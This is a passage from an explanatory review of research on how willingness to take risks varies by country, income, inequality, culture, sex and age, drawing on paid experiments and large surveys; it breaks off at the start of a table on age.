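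The students' fields of study also varied between countries. Economics students made up 96 per cent of the Brazilian sample, while the Chilean and Cambodian samples had none. In Colombia, 80 per cent studied mathematics or engineering. Social science students had an α for gains about 0.10 lower than economics students. That is more than half of the gap between Ethiopia and the United States, so differences in α between countries may partly reflect which students took part. Field of study made no significant difference to β, so comparing β between countries is safer.

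A more serious worry is that university students in poor countries may come from unusually rich families. Within a country, richer people tend to accept more risk, so testing students could make a poor country look more risk-tolerant than it is. To check this, Vieider and other colleagues gave the same type of task to a representative sample of rural Ethiopians. The villagers' risk preferences were similar to the Ethiopian students', and they accepted more risk than the Western students. This is strong evidence for Ethiopia, but the other poor countries could differ.

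### Do the country rankings agree?

In a larger survey, *Risk Preferences Around the World*, Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015) asked students in 53 countries about hypothetical gambles. On average, students in every country avoided risk when they stood to gain and sought it when they stood to lose. In the paid experiment, however, students in several poor countries preferred a 50% chance of €20 to a sure €10.

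L'Haridon and Vieider object to how the larger survey measured preferences. The survey asked students how much they would pay for a gamble with possible gains, and a buyer may count the price as a loss. For example, a person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (a λ of 2), but otherwise treats money and probabilities at face value, would choose an even chance of winning €100 over any sure payment below €50. The same person would pay only €33 for that gamble, because the possible gain of €67 is then twice the possible loss of €33. The survey could therefore record loss aversion as risk aversion. It also asked too few questions to estimate separate probability weights for gains and losses.

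To compare the paid experiment with the Global Preference Survey, the table below averages each region's country estimates of β for gains. A lower value means more willingness to take risks. The table leaves out Kyrgyzstan, which doesn't clearly belong to any of the regions.

| Region | Global Preference Survey score | Average β in the paid experiment | Countries in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
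| Sub-Saharan Africa | +0.34 | 0.81 | 3 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | +0.16 | 0.81 | 2 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | +0.15 | 1.05 | 2 (no Canada) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −0.03 | 0.87 | 7 |
| South and East Asia | −0.10 | 0.91 | 7 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 | 0.97 | 3 |

Without the third row, the two orders match. This is reassuring because the methods were so different, with one study paying students for 28 decisions and the other asking the general public a few hypothetical questions. But some of the averages come from only two or three countries, and countries within a region can differ widely. South Africa's β, for example, is 0.99, which is much closer to the United States' β than to Nigeria's 0.69.

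The United States and Australia move from third place to last. Slightly more than half of the Global Preference Survey score comes from people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, and l'Haridon and Vieider argue that such ratings capture more than risk preference. Americans and Australians may describe themselves as risk-takers more readily than they take risks with money. Separate country averages for the survey's self-rating and its hypothetical choices would help test this. If Americans were also above average on the choices alone, something else would have to explain the drop, perhaps the difference between students and the general public.

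Becker and colleagues compared the available international datasets and also found broadly similar patterns, with some systematic differences between methods. These differences can reverse which of two countries appears more risk-averse. In Weber and Hsee's study of the prices people would pay for risky options, Chinese respondents were clearly less risk-averse than Americans. In the paid experiment, they were only slightly less risk-averse, with a certainty equivalent for the even-chance gamble of €9.60, compared with €9.10 for Americans. The Global Preference Survey found that the Chinese were less willing than average to take risks and Americans were more willing.

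## Do wealth and culture explain why countries differ?

National income, inequality, family ties and ancestry are all correlated with a country's average willingness to take risks. These correlations are weak, and researchers have not established which are causal. Income is the most puzzling, because richer people tend to take more risk than poorer people in the same country, yet people in richer countries take less risk on average.

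### The risk-income paradox

Bouchouicha and Vieider (2019), in *Growth, Entrepreneurship, and Risk-Tolerance*, call this combination the risk-income paradox. They used the answers of about 107,000 people in 78 countries to the World Values Survey question about adventure and taking risks. People answered on a six-point scale between 2005 and 2014.

This question is about excitement as much as money, so Bouchouicha and Vieider compared the answers with paid choices. In a district of the Indian state of Karnataka, they put the question to about 450 people and measured each person's certainty equivalent for an even chance of winning 450 rupees. People who saw themselves as more adventurous had higher certainty equivalents, but the link was weak. Each additional unit on the survey question went with an increase of only about 8 rupees, for a gamble with an expected value of 225 rupees. The link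 was somewhat stronger for national averages, which had a correlation of about 0.4 with students' paid choices in 23 countries.

Within countries, people whose household income was one standard deviation higher scored 0.07 standard deviations higher on willingness to take risks. This difference fell to about 0.04 after adjusting for age, sex, education, marital status, health and life satisfaction. People who called themselves upper class also scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those who called themselves working or lower class.

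Between countries, the relationship was reversed, and people in richer countries tended to be less willing to take risks. The correlation between a country's average willingness to take risks and the logarithm of its income per head was −0.34. Bouchouicha and Vieider estimated that the average falls by 0.112 standard deviations for each unit of the natural logarithm, so a country ten times as rich as another scores 0.26 standard deviations lower (0.112 × ln 10). With a gap of that size, a random person from the poorer country would be more willing to take risks than a random person from the richer one about 57 per cent of the time.

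Both patterns can hold at once, as in two imaginary countries with incomes per head of $2,000 and $40,000. The scores below come from applying the two estimates to these countries, and are in standard deviations from the two countries' average.

| Country | Household income one SD below the national average | Average household income | Household income one SD above the national average |
|---|---|---|---|
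| Poor | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Rich | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.10 |

In each country, the better-off household scores higher. But the better-off household in the rich country scores below the worse-off household in the poor one, despite having many times its income. How much money a person has therefore can't explain both patterns. Concluding from the national averages that getting richer makes a person more cautious would also be a mistake, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

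Not every study supports the within-country half of the paradox. Bouchouicha and Vieider list several that found no link between income and risk preference, and others with mixed results. Their own income data are also rough, because respondents placed their household in one of ten income groups and tended to choose the middle ones. In a separate European survey, the median correlation between this kind of self-placement and reported income was 0.63. Such errors usually make a link look weaker than it is.

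The between-country pattern, in which people in poorer countries take more risks, held up better. Adjusting for age, sex, education, democracy, legal tradition, distance from the equator and continent only shrank the coefficient on national income from −0.112 to −0.081. The adjustment for age matters because poor countries have younger populations and young people take more risks, so age alone could have produced the pattern.

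### Are the students in poor countries just unusually rich?

The paid experiment with students also found more willingness to take risks in poor countries, but the students there may have come from unusually rich families. The World Values Survey avoids this problem by sampling the general population, but it doesn't pay people for their choices. The study of rural Ethiopians in the previous section sampled ordinary households and paid them for their choices.

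In *Measuring risk preferences in rural Ethiopia*, Vieider, Beyene and colleagues (2018) gave the paid task to 504 heads of household in 36 villages in the Ethiopian highlands. The villages are in three regions that together hold about 80 per cent of the country's population. Nine in ten participants were men, nine in ten worked mainly in farming, and 38 per cent could not read.

The interviewers laid banknotes on a table beside 20 coloured ping-pong balls and showed participants how many of the balls would win, without ever mentioning probabilities. The prize was always 40 birr, worth about six US dollars in local purchasing power, and most participants lived on less than two dollars a day. The rest of the procedure followed the student experiment, with seven gambles and sure amounts that rose from 0 to 40 birr in steps of one birr.

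| Chance of winning 40 birr | Expected value | Average certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 10.9 |
| 30% | 12 | 18.1 |
| 50% | 20 | 23.0 |
| 70% | 28 | 27.1 |
| 95% | 38 | 34.4 |

The average villager valued an even chance of winning 40 birr at 23 birr, which is more than the gamble pays on average. As with the Ethiopian students, random switching can't explain this result. The villagers' valuation was 58 per cent of the prize, compared with about 56 per cent for Ethiopian men and 46 per cent for American men in the student experiment in the previous section.

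Across all seven gambles, the villagers were slightly more cautious than the Ethiopian students, so the students may have been somewhat unrepresentative. But the difference is far too small to explain the gap between Ethiopia and most Western countries. Bouchouicha and Vieider cite a comparison in Vietnam where students and villagers also resembled each other.

The study also found the within-country half of the paradox. Subsistence farmers can seldom say how much they earn, so Vieider and colleagues used land size as a proxy for income. In another survey of much the same area, the two had a correlation of 0.32. Farmers with one standard deviation more land (about 1.6 hectares) had a certainty equivalent about 1.1 birr higher for the even-chance gamble. By comparison, the gap between the villagers and the American students is almost 5 birr when scaled to the same prize. Measures of wealth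 such as livestock and housing showed no clear link with risk preference.

Many earlier studies described poor farmers as very risk-averse. Some used a list of gambles designed by the economist Hans Binswanger, which contains no option that only a risk-seeker would choose, so anyone who picks at random looks risk-averse. Vieider and colleagues used lists on which people could show either risk aversion or risk seeking, at least when the odds were close to even.

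Their experiment involved only gains, however. If the farmers are as loss-averse as the Ethiopian students, they may still avoid a new seed that could cost them the harvest, even if they like gambling for a prize.

### Cause and effect

Within a country, higher income could make people more willing to take risks, since a household with savings can survive a bad year. Willingness to take risks could also raise income by leading people into jobs that pay more on average but are less secure. In the World Values Survey, people who scored one standard deviation higher on willingness to take risks had about 6 per cent higher odds of being self-employed. Bouchouicha and Vieider suggest that the two effects may reinforce each other. Education and health could also affect both income and risk preference, and a survey that measures everything at one time can't separate these possibilities.

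None of this explains why richer countries are more cautious. If higher income made people more willing to take risks, or if that willingness raised their income, richer countries should be less cautious, provided nothing else differed between countries.

Bouchouicha and Vieider tested an evolutionary explanation by the economists Oded Galor and Stelios Michalopoulos. In a society close to subsistence, families with more income raise more surviving children. Risk-takers earn more on average, so they raise more children, who tend to resemble them. As incomes rise, children become expensive compared with other things parents could buy. According to the model, risk-takers respond sooner by having fewer children, so their share of the population shrinks. Countries that grew rich early have had more generations for this to happen, so risk-takers should be rarer there today, even if they still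 earn more than their neighbours.

The theory predicts that risk-takers have more children than other people in very poor societies and fewer in rich ones, whether parents pass on their risk preferences through genes or upbringing. Risk-takers did have fewer children in most of the rich countries surveyed, but the link was weak or absent in many poor ones. Across 76 countries, the link between risk-taking and family size tended to be more negative where national income was higher (a correlation of −0.43). The estimates imply that risk-takers have more children only where income per head is below about $2,900, and just six countries were that poor.

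Age could produce some of this pattern. Older people have had more time to have children and are less willing to take risks, so risk-takers will appear to have smaller families even if risk preference has no effect on family size. The main regressions adjust for education and income, but age is not among the listed adjustments. If willingness to take risks falls less with age where living conditions are harsh, the link with family size would also be weaker in poor countries. The results are consistent with the evolutionary theory but are not strong evidence for it.

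Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti proposed a second theory, that parents raise their children to take risks when they expect the children to benefit from it. Willingness to take risks should then be higher where entrepreneurs earn much more than employees, but the simple correlation was slightly negative, at −0.22. It should also be higher where the economy has grown fast. That correlation was positive, at 0.29, but disappeared after adjustment for other national characteristics. Parents might also prepare their children for a dangerous environment, which would fit the paradox, since life is riskier in poor countries. Bouchouicha and Vieider used death rates as a proxy for such dangers and found no better support for the theory.

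### Income inequality

Income may also matter relative to other people's, since someone who earns much less than the people around them may gamble to catch up. Pickard, Dohmen and van Landeghem (2024), in *Inequality and Risk Preference*, tested this by combining the Global Preference Survey with data on inequality in its 76 countries. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it.

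Countries with a Gini index one standard deviation higher (about 8.5 points) scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on willingness to take risks. The correlation was 0.35. Other measures of inequality, such as the share of income going to the richest tenth, gave similar results. Pickard and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Keith Payne and colleagues, who showed participants what earlier players had supposedly earned in a gambling game. Participants who saw more unequal earnings took more risk, even though average earnings were the same. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between countries, but it concerns short-term behavior in a game.

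The claim that inequality increases risk-taking is less secure for countries, because a society with many risk-takers may become unequal when some of them succeed and others fail. Pickard and colleagues therefore predicted each country's inequality from inequality in nearby countries and used only the predicted part, since risk-taking in Peru, for example, can hardly determine how unequal Bolivia is. The estimated effect remained positive, at 0.015 to 0.024 standard deviations for each Gini point. A second method, based on regional changes in inequality over time, gave 0.011 to 0.013.

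Both methods assume that a country's neighbours are related to its risk preferences only through inequality. This is doubtful, because neighbouring countries also share history, religion, climate and often language. Pickard and colleagues found a similar result after adjusting for the neighbours' average risk preference, but one adjustment can't remove everything that neighbours have in common. Latin America is also an awkward case for the theory, because it is among the most unequal regions in the world but its average score in the Global Preference Survey is slightly below zero.

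The evidence about who responds to inequality is mixed too. As the theory predicts, inequality was linked to risk-taking only among people who were dissatisfied with their household income. But dissatisfied people were generally less willing to take risks than satisfied people. By the paper's estimates, they become more willing only at a Gini index of roughly 50 or more, which few countries reach. Dissatisfaction with income therefore doesn't seem to turn most people into risk-takers, although dissatisfied people may be less cautious in an unequal country than in an equal one.

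The results for inequality also conflict with those for national income. Both research teams estimated the effects of inequality and national income together. The next table shows the implied changes in average willingness to take risks, in standard deviations.

| Difference between two countries | World Values Survey | Global Preference Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head ten times as high | −0.22 (significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
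| Gini index 10 points higher | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.15 (significant) |

Income is related to countries' risk preferences in the World Values Survey and inequality isn't, while the Global Preference Survey shows the reverse. The teams studied somewhat different countries and adjusted for different factors, and only Bouchouicha and Vieider included genetic distance. Differences between the surveys themselves probably explain part of the disagreement, since their country rankings agree only weakly. An explanation of country differences based on one survey may therefore not hold in the other.

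### Family support and perceived risk

Differences in risk-taking may also reflect how much risk people face. Someone whose relatives would help after a loss has less to fear from a bad investment than someone who would bear the loss alone. The psychologists Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber proposed this idea, which they call the cushion hypothesis, to explain a result that surprised them.

In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) asked 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai to make hypothetical choices between sure amounts and coin tosses for up to 2,000 dollars or yuan. On a scale from 1 (always choosing the safer option) to 8 (always choosing the riskier one), the Chinese students averaged 4.2 and the Americans 3.4. Yet students in both countries predicted that Americans would take more risk.

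According to the cushion hypothesis, people in a collectivist society such as China can rely more on relatives and friends for money. The hypothesis applies only to losses that others can share, such as a debt, and not to an illness or a failed exam. Hsee and Weber therefore compared investment, medical and academic decisions in a second study, and found that Chinese students took more risk than Americans only in investments. This is harder to explain if Chinese students simply like risk more.

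If the cushion is real, investments should also seem less risky to the people who have it. Weber and Hsee examined this in the four-country study mentioned earlier. They asked 283 students to consider 12 investments, each with possible gains and losses. One offered a 56 per cent chance of gaining 400 dollars, a 38 per cent chance of losing 150 and a 6 per cent chance of losing 750. Students rated the risk of each investment from 0 to 100 and named the highest price they would pay for it. The researchers then fitted this equation to each student's answers:

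price = a + b × expected value + c × perceived risk

A negative c means the student offered less for investments that seemed riskier, even when their expected value was the same. The last column of the table gives the share of students whose c was clearly negative.

| Students | Average perceived risk | Clearly averse to perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 76% |
| Germany | 47 | 71% |
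| Poland | 47 | 70% |
| China | 42 | 67% |

The Chinese students saw the least risk and offered 487 dollars on average, compared with 320 for the Americans. Both groups offered less than the investments' average value of 682 dollars, so both were risk-averse by the usual definition. Most students in every country disliked the risk they perceived, and the share who did (last column) did not differ significantly between countries.

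These results don't show that attitudes towards perceived risk are the same everywhere. The average value of c was −1.59 for Americans and −0.66 for the Chinese, a large difference that was only marginally significant, and the sample included just 31 German students. Weber and Hsee also did not ask anyone how much help they could expect from their families. They relied instead on the four countries having the same order by perceived risk as by individualism. With four countries, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24.

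The Global Preference Survey allows a broader test. Across countries, average willingness to take risks has a correlation of −0.01 with individualism, the national characteristic Weber and Hsee used, so individualism doesn't help predict risk preference. The correlation with the strength of family ties is +0.34. Strong family ties are closer to the idea of a cushion than collectivism in general, so this result fits the hypothesis better. But poor countries often have strong family ties too, and the correlation can't show whether families cover each other's losses.

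The correlation of −0.38 with Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence about causes, because the index is meant to measure discomfort with uncertainty. Saying that people in a country avoid risk because their culture avoids uncertainty comes close to repeating the observation.

If the cushion hypothesis is right and people invest boldly because their families would help them if they lost money, someone without such a family should invest more cautiously, whatever the national average. Two people equally willing to bear a loss may then choose differently because one would bear less of it.

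### Ancestry and climate

Some researchers look for the origins of national differences in early human migration. Modern humans spread from East Africa, and populations that separated longer ago have accumulated more genetic differences. Bouchouicha and Vieider found that, at the same national income, populations genetically more distant from Ethiopia were less willing to take risks. The association disappeared when they adjusted for democracy and legal tradition, but a weaker one returned when they also adjusted for geography.

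They note that this agrees with work by Anke Becker, Benjamin Enke, Armin Falk and Thomas Dohmen, who link differences in risk preference between today's populations to how long ago their ancestors separated. Such results don't show that genes cause the differences. Genetic distance measures time apart, and populations that separated long ago have also had more time to develop different languages, customs and ways of making a living, and parents can pass on habits as well as genes.

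A national characteristic can easily predict risk preference without causing it, and climate may be an example. In the analysis by Pickard and colleagues, inequality alone accounted for 12 per cent of the variance in country averages, and inequality and national income together accounted for 14 per cent. Adding rainfall, temperature and a few features of the terrain raised this to 29 per cent. People in drier and hotter countries were more willing to take risks. Perhaps people become used to risk where harvests are uncertain, but sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East, which are hot, also differ from Europe in many other ways.

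Geography predicts other traits more clearly. Falk and colleagues found that patience, trust and readiness to retaliate all rise with distance from the equator, but they do not list willingness to take risks among these traits.

### What a comparison of countries can show

Even a large survey gives only one average per country. With 76 countries, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.14 and 0.53. Researchers can also choose from hundreds of national statistics. If they tried 20 that had nothing to do with risk preference, they should expect one to correlate with it at the 5 per cent significance level by chance.

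Countries are also not independent cases. Ghana and Nigeria, or Norway and Sweden, resemble each other partly because they have influenced each other and share much of their past. If a region happens to have both high inequality and people who are willing to take risks, counting each of its countries separately can make one coincidence look like repeated evidence that the two are linked.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. When countries cluster into regions, the number of independent cases is approximately

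n / (1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂)

Countries in the same region tend to be alike, so the 76 countries in the Global Preference Survey provide less information than 76 independent ones would. They fall into seven regions, with about 11 countries in each, and differences between regions account for roughly 30 per cent of the variance in countries' average risk preferences. If such differences account for 60 per cent of the variance in inequality, the 76 countries provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. A correlation across 27 independent countries has to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the correlation of 0.35 between inequality and risk preferences would not be significant.

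Comparing countries on the same continent reduces this problem, so it matters that Bouchouicha and Vieider's result for national income held after adjusting for continent. But researchers can only adjust for characteristics they have thought of and measured.

Inequality would also explain very little about how individuals differ, even if the correlation of 0.35 were entirely causal. It would account for about 12 per cent of the variance between countries, but only 9 per cent of the variance in the Global Preference Survey is between countries. Inequality would therefore account for about 1 per cent of the variance among people.

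Migrants offer a better way to separate culture from surroundings. Children of immigrants who grow up in the same country share its economy, laws and climate, but their parents brought different customs. Galor and Viacheslav Savitskiy studied such families and predicted that loss aversion would be stronger in people whose ancestors came from places where bad weather tended to strike whole regions at once, and for years in a row. Bouchouicha and Vieider report that the prediction held among second-generation migrants, with a preference for job security as one sign of loss aversion. Since these people did not live in their ancestors' climate, the effect must come from something they inherited from their parents, whether cultural or genetic.

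## How large is the difference between women and men?

On average, women are slightly less willing to take risks than men, and the direction is the same in nearly every country surveyed. The size of the difference depends on the method, ranging from zero in one paid task to about half a standard deviation in others.

### The worldwide estimate

In the Global Preference Survey, women scored 0.17 standard deviations lower than men in the same country on willingness to take risks, after Falk and colleagues adjusted for age and self-rated mathematical ability. The gap was 0.18 when they compared people within the same state or province. With a gap of this size, a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 55 per cent of the time.

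In *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, Falk and Hermle (2018) found a gap of 0.168 after also adjusting for education and household income. The gap was similar without any adjustments.

Measurement error makes the difference look smaller than it is, as it does for differences between regions. If the test–retest correlation is 0.5 to 0.6, correcting for this error raises the gap to between 0.24 and 0.27 standard deviations of true preferences within a country. A randomly chosen man would then be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman about 57 per cent of the time. Sex accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance in measured scores, compared with 9 per cent for country.

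The direction of the gap is much more consistent than its small size would suggest. Falk and colleagues estimated the gap separately for each of 76 countries, and women were less willing to take risks in 72 of them (95 per cent). In 82 per cent of those countries the difference was significant at the 10 per cent level. Many of the non-significant results could be due to chance, because a sample of 1,000 people will sometimes miss a gap this small. But if the true gap were the same everywhere, it should have the same direction in practically all 76 samples. The four exceptions therefore suggest that the gap varies between countries.

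### Why the size depends on the task

The measured difference in risk taking between women and men varies widely across paid experiments. The table uses average results for four common tasks from *Gender differences in risk attitudes* (Filippin, 2022). The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Task | What participants decide | Average gap (SD) | Chance that a random man takes more risk than a random woman |
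|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb task | How many boxes to collect, when one hidden bomb destroys all earnings | 0 | 50% |
| Holt–Laury | Which of two gambles to take, in ten pairs with changing odds | 0.17 | 55% |
| Eckel–Grossman | Which one of five options to take, from a sure amount to a large gamble | 0.55 | 65% |
| Investment game | How much money to put into a risky investment | 0.55 | 65% |

The Holt–Laury figure comes from the largest collection of data. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, found that more than 500 papers cited the Holt–Laury task but only 20 reported results for women and men separately. They asked the other researchers for their data and assembled results from 54 published studies with 7,654 participants.

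In the original version of the task, the safer gamble pays $2 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both gambles and rises from 10 per cent in the first pair to 100 per cent in the last. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer gamble four times and then switches. Women chose the safer gamble 5.78 times on average, and men 5.46 times. The standard deviation was 1.89, so the gap of 0.32 is 0.17 standard deviations.

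Filippin and Crosetto also estimated that women's relative risk aversion, γ, was higher than men's by 0.04 to 0.09, depending on how the model treats random mistakes. By these estimates, a woman would value an even chance of $50 or $150 at only about $0.50 to $1.20 less than a man would.

In the investment game, participants divide a sum between a safe account and an investment that is equally likely to pay 2.5 times the amount invested or nothing. Men usually invest 10 to 15 per cent more of the initial sum than women do. The original Eckel–Grossman task offers a sure 16 dollars and four gambles with even odds, the riskiest of which pays 48 dollars or nothing. Both tasks include a riskless option and keep the odds at 50–50 while changing the amounts. The Holt–Laury task does neither, and Filippin and Crosetto could not tell which feature was responsible.

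Filippin later favoured the presence of a riskless option as the explanation. If he is right, part of the gap reflects how strongly people are drawn to certainty, rather than how they rank one gamble against another. That distinction would matter for a choice between two jobs when neither offers certainty.

However, the Global Preference Survey's choices also include a sure payment and 50–50 odds, and its gap is only 0.17 to 0.18. The self-rating in the score and careless answers could both shrink the gap, but even the corrected estimate of 0.27 is only half the gap in the investment game. Either these two features matter less outside the laboratory, or something else about the tasks contributes to the gap.

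Another reason the gap may depend on the task is that women and men weight probabilities differently. In a paid experiment with students, l'Haridon and Vieider found that the gender difference came mainly from probability weighting, although their main model could not attribute the difference to the utility of money.

A small difference in sensitivity to probability can even reverse the gap. The person in the earlier example has an α of 0.65 and a β of 1 in Prelec's formula. A second person might have the same β but an α of 0.55. These values are only illustrative.

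| Chance of winning €20 | Certainty equivalent at α = 0.65 | Certainty equivalent at α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | €4.00 | €4.50 |
| 1/2 | €9.10 | €8.80 |
| 7/8 | €15.30 | €14.40 |

The second person is less sensitive to probability, so they take more risk when the chance of winning is small and less when it is large. If women are less sensitive to probability than men, they would appear more risk-averse than men in an experiment with mostly high chances of winning, and might appear less risk-averse in one with mostly small chances.

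Psychologists have studied a wider range of risks, including smoking, driving and gambling. A 1999 meta-analysis by James Byrnes, David Miller and William Schafer combined 150 such studies. According to Filippin and Crosetto, it found that men took more risk in most categories, but the difference was usually small and some studies found the reverse. Women and men may also differ in how dangerous they think driving or smoking is, so a gap in these behaviors isn't necessarily a gap in risk preference.

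### A small difference or a difference in kind?

The economist Julie Nelson argues that the average differences between women and men are small and the two groups overlap a lot, but researchers have reported the differences as if women and men were different kinds of decision-makers. "Women are more risk-averse than men" is true of the averages in the Global Preference Survey, but a reader may think it describes most women and most men.

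With a gap of 0.17 standard deviations, the bell curves for women and men overlap by 93 per cent, and women make up about 53 per cent of the more cautious half of the population. At 0.55, the largest gap in the table of tasks, the overlap is still 78 per cent. Filippin and Crosetto, citing Nelson's work, write that predicting a person's sex accurately from risk aversion alone would require a gap of at least 2 standard deviations. That is about the size of the height difference between young American women and men. Sex is therefore a weak guide to an individual's risk preference and a weak basis for setting an AI system's default.

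Small average differences can matter more at the extremes. If women's and men's scores are equally spread out, a gap of 0.17 means men make up about 59 per cent of the most risk-tolerant 5 per cent of people. An occupation that attracts only such people could have noticeably more men than women, even though women and men are nearly alike overall.

Nelson has also suggested that researchers may report gender differences selectively, mentioning them when they are significant and omitting them when they are not. Crosetto, Filippin and Heider (2014) tested for this bias in studies that used the Holt–Laury task. These studies suited the test because most of the researchers had little interest in gender and used the task only to adjust for risk preference while studying something else. Filippin and Crosetto report that the test found no evidence of selective reporting. This result may not apply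 to studies designed to look for a gender difference.

In a review cited by Falk and colleagues, the economist Muriel Niederle notes that roughly 40 per cent of studies find no gender difference and that many of the samples may have been too small to detect one. A study needs about 1,100 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.17 at the 5 per cent significance level, but only about 100 to detect a gap of 0.55 with the same reliability.

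Only 5 of the 54 published Holt–Laury studies found a significant difference between women and men. This is weak evidence that there is no difference, because the studies averaged only about 120 usable participants. With a true gap of 0.17, a study of that size would find a significant difference about 16 per cent of the time, so we should expect about eight significant results, which is not far from five.

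Including non-significant results, women were more risk-averse on average in 41 of the 54 studies, and men in 12. If there were no true difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in ten thousand times.

The Global Preference Survey is the best evidence against the suspicion that the gap comes from small or selective studies. Its samples were large and representative, and the gap had the same direction in nearly all of them. But this consistency in direction doesn't address Nelson's objection about the size of the gap.

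### Is the gap larger in richer and more equal countries?

Two theories make opposite predictions about how the gap varies between countries. According to social role theory, women and men develop different preferences because society gives them different roles. The gap should then shrink as countries become richer and more equal, because traditional roles weaken. According to what Falk and Hermle call the resource hypothesis, people need money and independence before they can develop and express their own preferences. Women and men who are struggling to survive have the same pressing goal, so the gap should grow as both gain resources.

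Falk and Hermle tested these predictions with the Global Preference Survey. The gap in willingness to take risks was larger in richer countries (a correlation of 0.37 with the logarithm of income per head) and in countries with more gender equality (a correlation of 0.34). The gaps in the survey's other five traits followed the same pattern, although the link with gender equality was not significant for one of them.

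These results favour the resource hypothesis, but Falk and Hermle don't claim to have ruled out an influence of gender roles or biology. The hypothesis also doesn't explain where the preferences come from. Women and men in rich countries might more freely express differences that are inborn, or differences that they learned from roles common to all societies.

The gap varies modestly between countries. If the gaps follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 0.18, and 95 per cent are above zero, their standard deviation is about 0.11. Given a correlation of 0.37 between the gap and log income, the expected gap is about 0.14 in a country one standard deviation below average in log income, and 0.22 in a country one standard deviation above. A random man would outscore a random woman about 54 per cent of the time in the poorer country and 56 per cent in the richer one.

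### The dispute over gender equality

Cerioli and Formozov (2024), in *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences in Economic Preferences*, reproduced Falk and Hermle's main results but objected to their measure of gender equality. Falk and Hermle's index combines the ratio of women to men in the labour force, the number of years since women gained the vote, and two established equality indices. Both established indices already include labour force participation, so the new index counts it three times. The date of women's suffrage is also a rough measure of equality. German women gained the vote in 1918, but married women in West Germany needed their husbands' permission to work until 1977.

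Cerioli and Formozov repeated the analysis with three established indices of gender equality, one from the World Economic Forum and two from the United Nations. They combined the gaps in all six traits into one measure, as Falk and Hermle had done, and compared countries with similar incomes. The combined gap was significantly related to equality only on the World Economic Forum's index. The link with national income was stronger and held with all three indices.

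For willingness to take risks alone, the result depends on which index measures gender equality. When Cerioli and Formozov adjusted for the World Economic Forum's index or the UN's Gender Development Index, the gap between women and men was related to income but not to equality. With the UN's Gender Inequality Index, it was related to equality but not to income.

This second result is weak evidence that equality itself matters. Critics of the Gender Inequality Index point out that it correlates strongly with economic development and includes measures of reproductive health, on which poor countries do badly, so it may be a proxy for income. Cerioli and Formozov also tested 18 combinations of traits and equality indices and found only two significant results, when chance alone would produce about one.

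The link with income is more robust, but differences in data quality could explain some of it. Random errors shrink the measured gap, and answers may be less reliable in poor countries. Suppose the true gap is 0.25 everywhere, and that true preferences make up 60 per cent of the variance in scores in rich countries but only 30 per cent in poor ones. The measured gap would then be 0.19 in rich countries and 0.14 in poor ones, and that difference is more than half of the contrast between richer and poorer countries estimated above.

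There is some evidence that errors differ between countries. In l'Haridon and Vieider's paid experiment, the random error was more than twice as large for Nigerian students as for American ones. But Kosfeld and colleagues found that the survey's staircase tracked paid choices about as well in Kenya as in Germany. Because Falk and Hermle had chosen the questions in Germany, they adjusted for how different each country's main language is from German, and the results barely changed. That adjustment accounts for translation problems better than for inattention or confusion.

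They also considered whether women in less equal countries might rate themselves against other women, and women in more equal countries against everyone. This would hide a gap in self-ratings in less equal countries. But when they combined the traits using only answers to concrete choices, the correlation with income was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.55 for self-ratings. So different standards of comparison are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although this check did not examine risk separately.

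Even if the gap is larger in richer countries, greater freedom to express preferences may not be the cause. Cerioli and Formozov speculate that companies in rich countries may reinforce gender stereotypes by using them to sell a wider range of products, but they don't test this. A larger gap also doesn't show whether women become more cautious as countries grow richer or men become less cautious.

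### Matrilineal and patriarchal societies

Researchers can also study the influence of culture by comparing societies in which women hold very different positions. In 2009, the economists Uri Gneezy, Kenneth Leonard and John List published a comparison of the patriarchal Maasai of Tanzania and the matrilineal Khasi of India, who trace descent and pass on inheritance through women.

The experiment mainly measured willingness to compete. Participants threw balls into a bucket and chose between a fixed payment for each success and a higher payment that they received only if they beat an opponent. Men chose to compete more often than women among the Maasai, but less often than women among the Khasi.

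Choosing to compete involves risk, but it also depends on confidence and on whether a person enjoys competition. The reversal therefore doesn't show that Khasi women are more willing to take risks than Khasi men. Gneezy and colleagues measured risk preference separately with the investment game, and Filippin and Crosetto list this as the only study in their review that found no gender gap in that game.

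This task usually produces a large gap between women and men, so the lack of one here is surprising and suggests that the gap is not inevitable. The result doesn't support the idea that patriarchy makes women cautious, because if that were true, the Maasai should have shown a clear gap. The resource hypothesis fits somewhat better, since both groups were poor by international standards, but two societies are too few to decide between the theories.

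## Does willingness to take risks fall with age?

In most countries, older people report less willingness to take risks than younger people. The gap between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old is over three times as large as the average gap between women and men. The age gap is harder to interpret, because people of different ages also grew up at different times.

### The age profile in the Global Preference Survey

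Falk and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of about 78,000 people, comparing people of the same country, sex and self-rated mathematical ability. If a is a person's age in years, the part of the score that depends on age is

−0.083 × (a/100) − 1.20 × (a/100)²

This comes to −0.065 at age 20 and −0.646 at age 70, a drop of 0.58 standard deviations. The last column of the table uses 0.95, the standard deviation within a typical country.

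| Age | Score compared with a 20-year-old (SD) | Chance that a random 20-year-old outscores a random person of this age |
|---|---|---|
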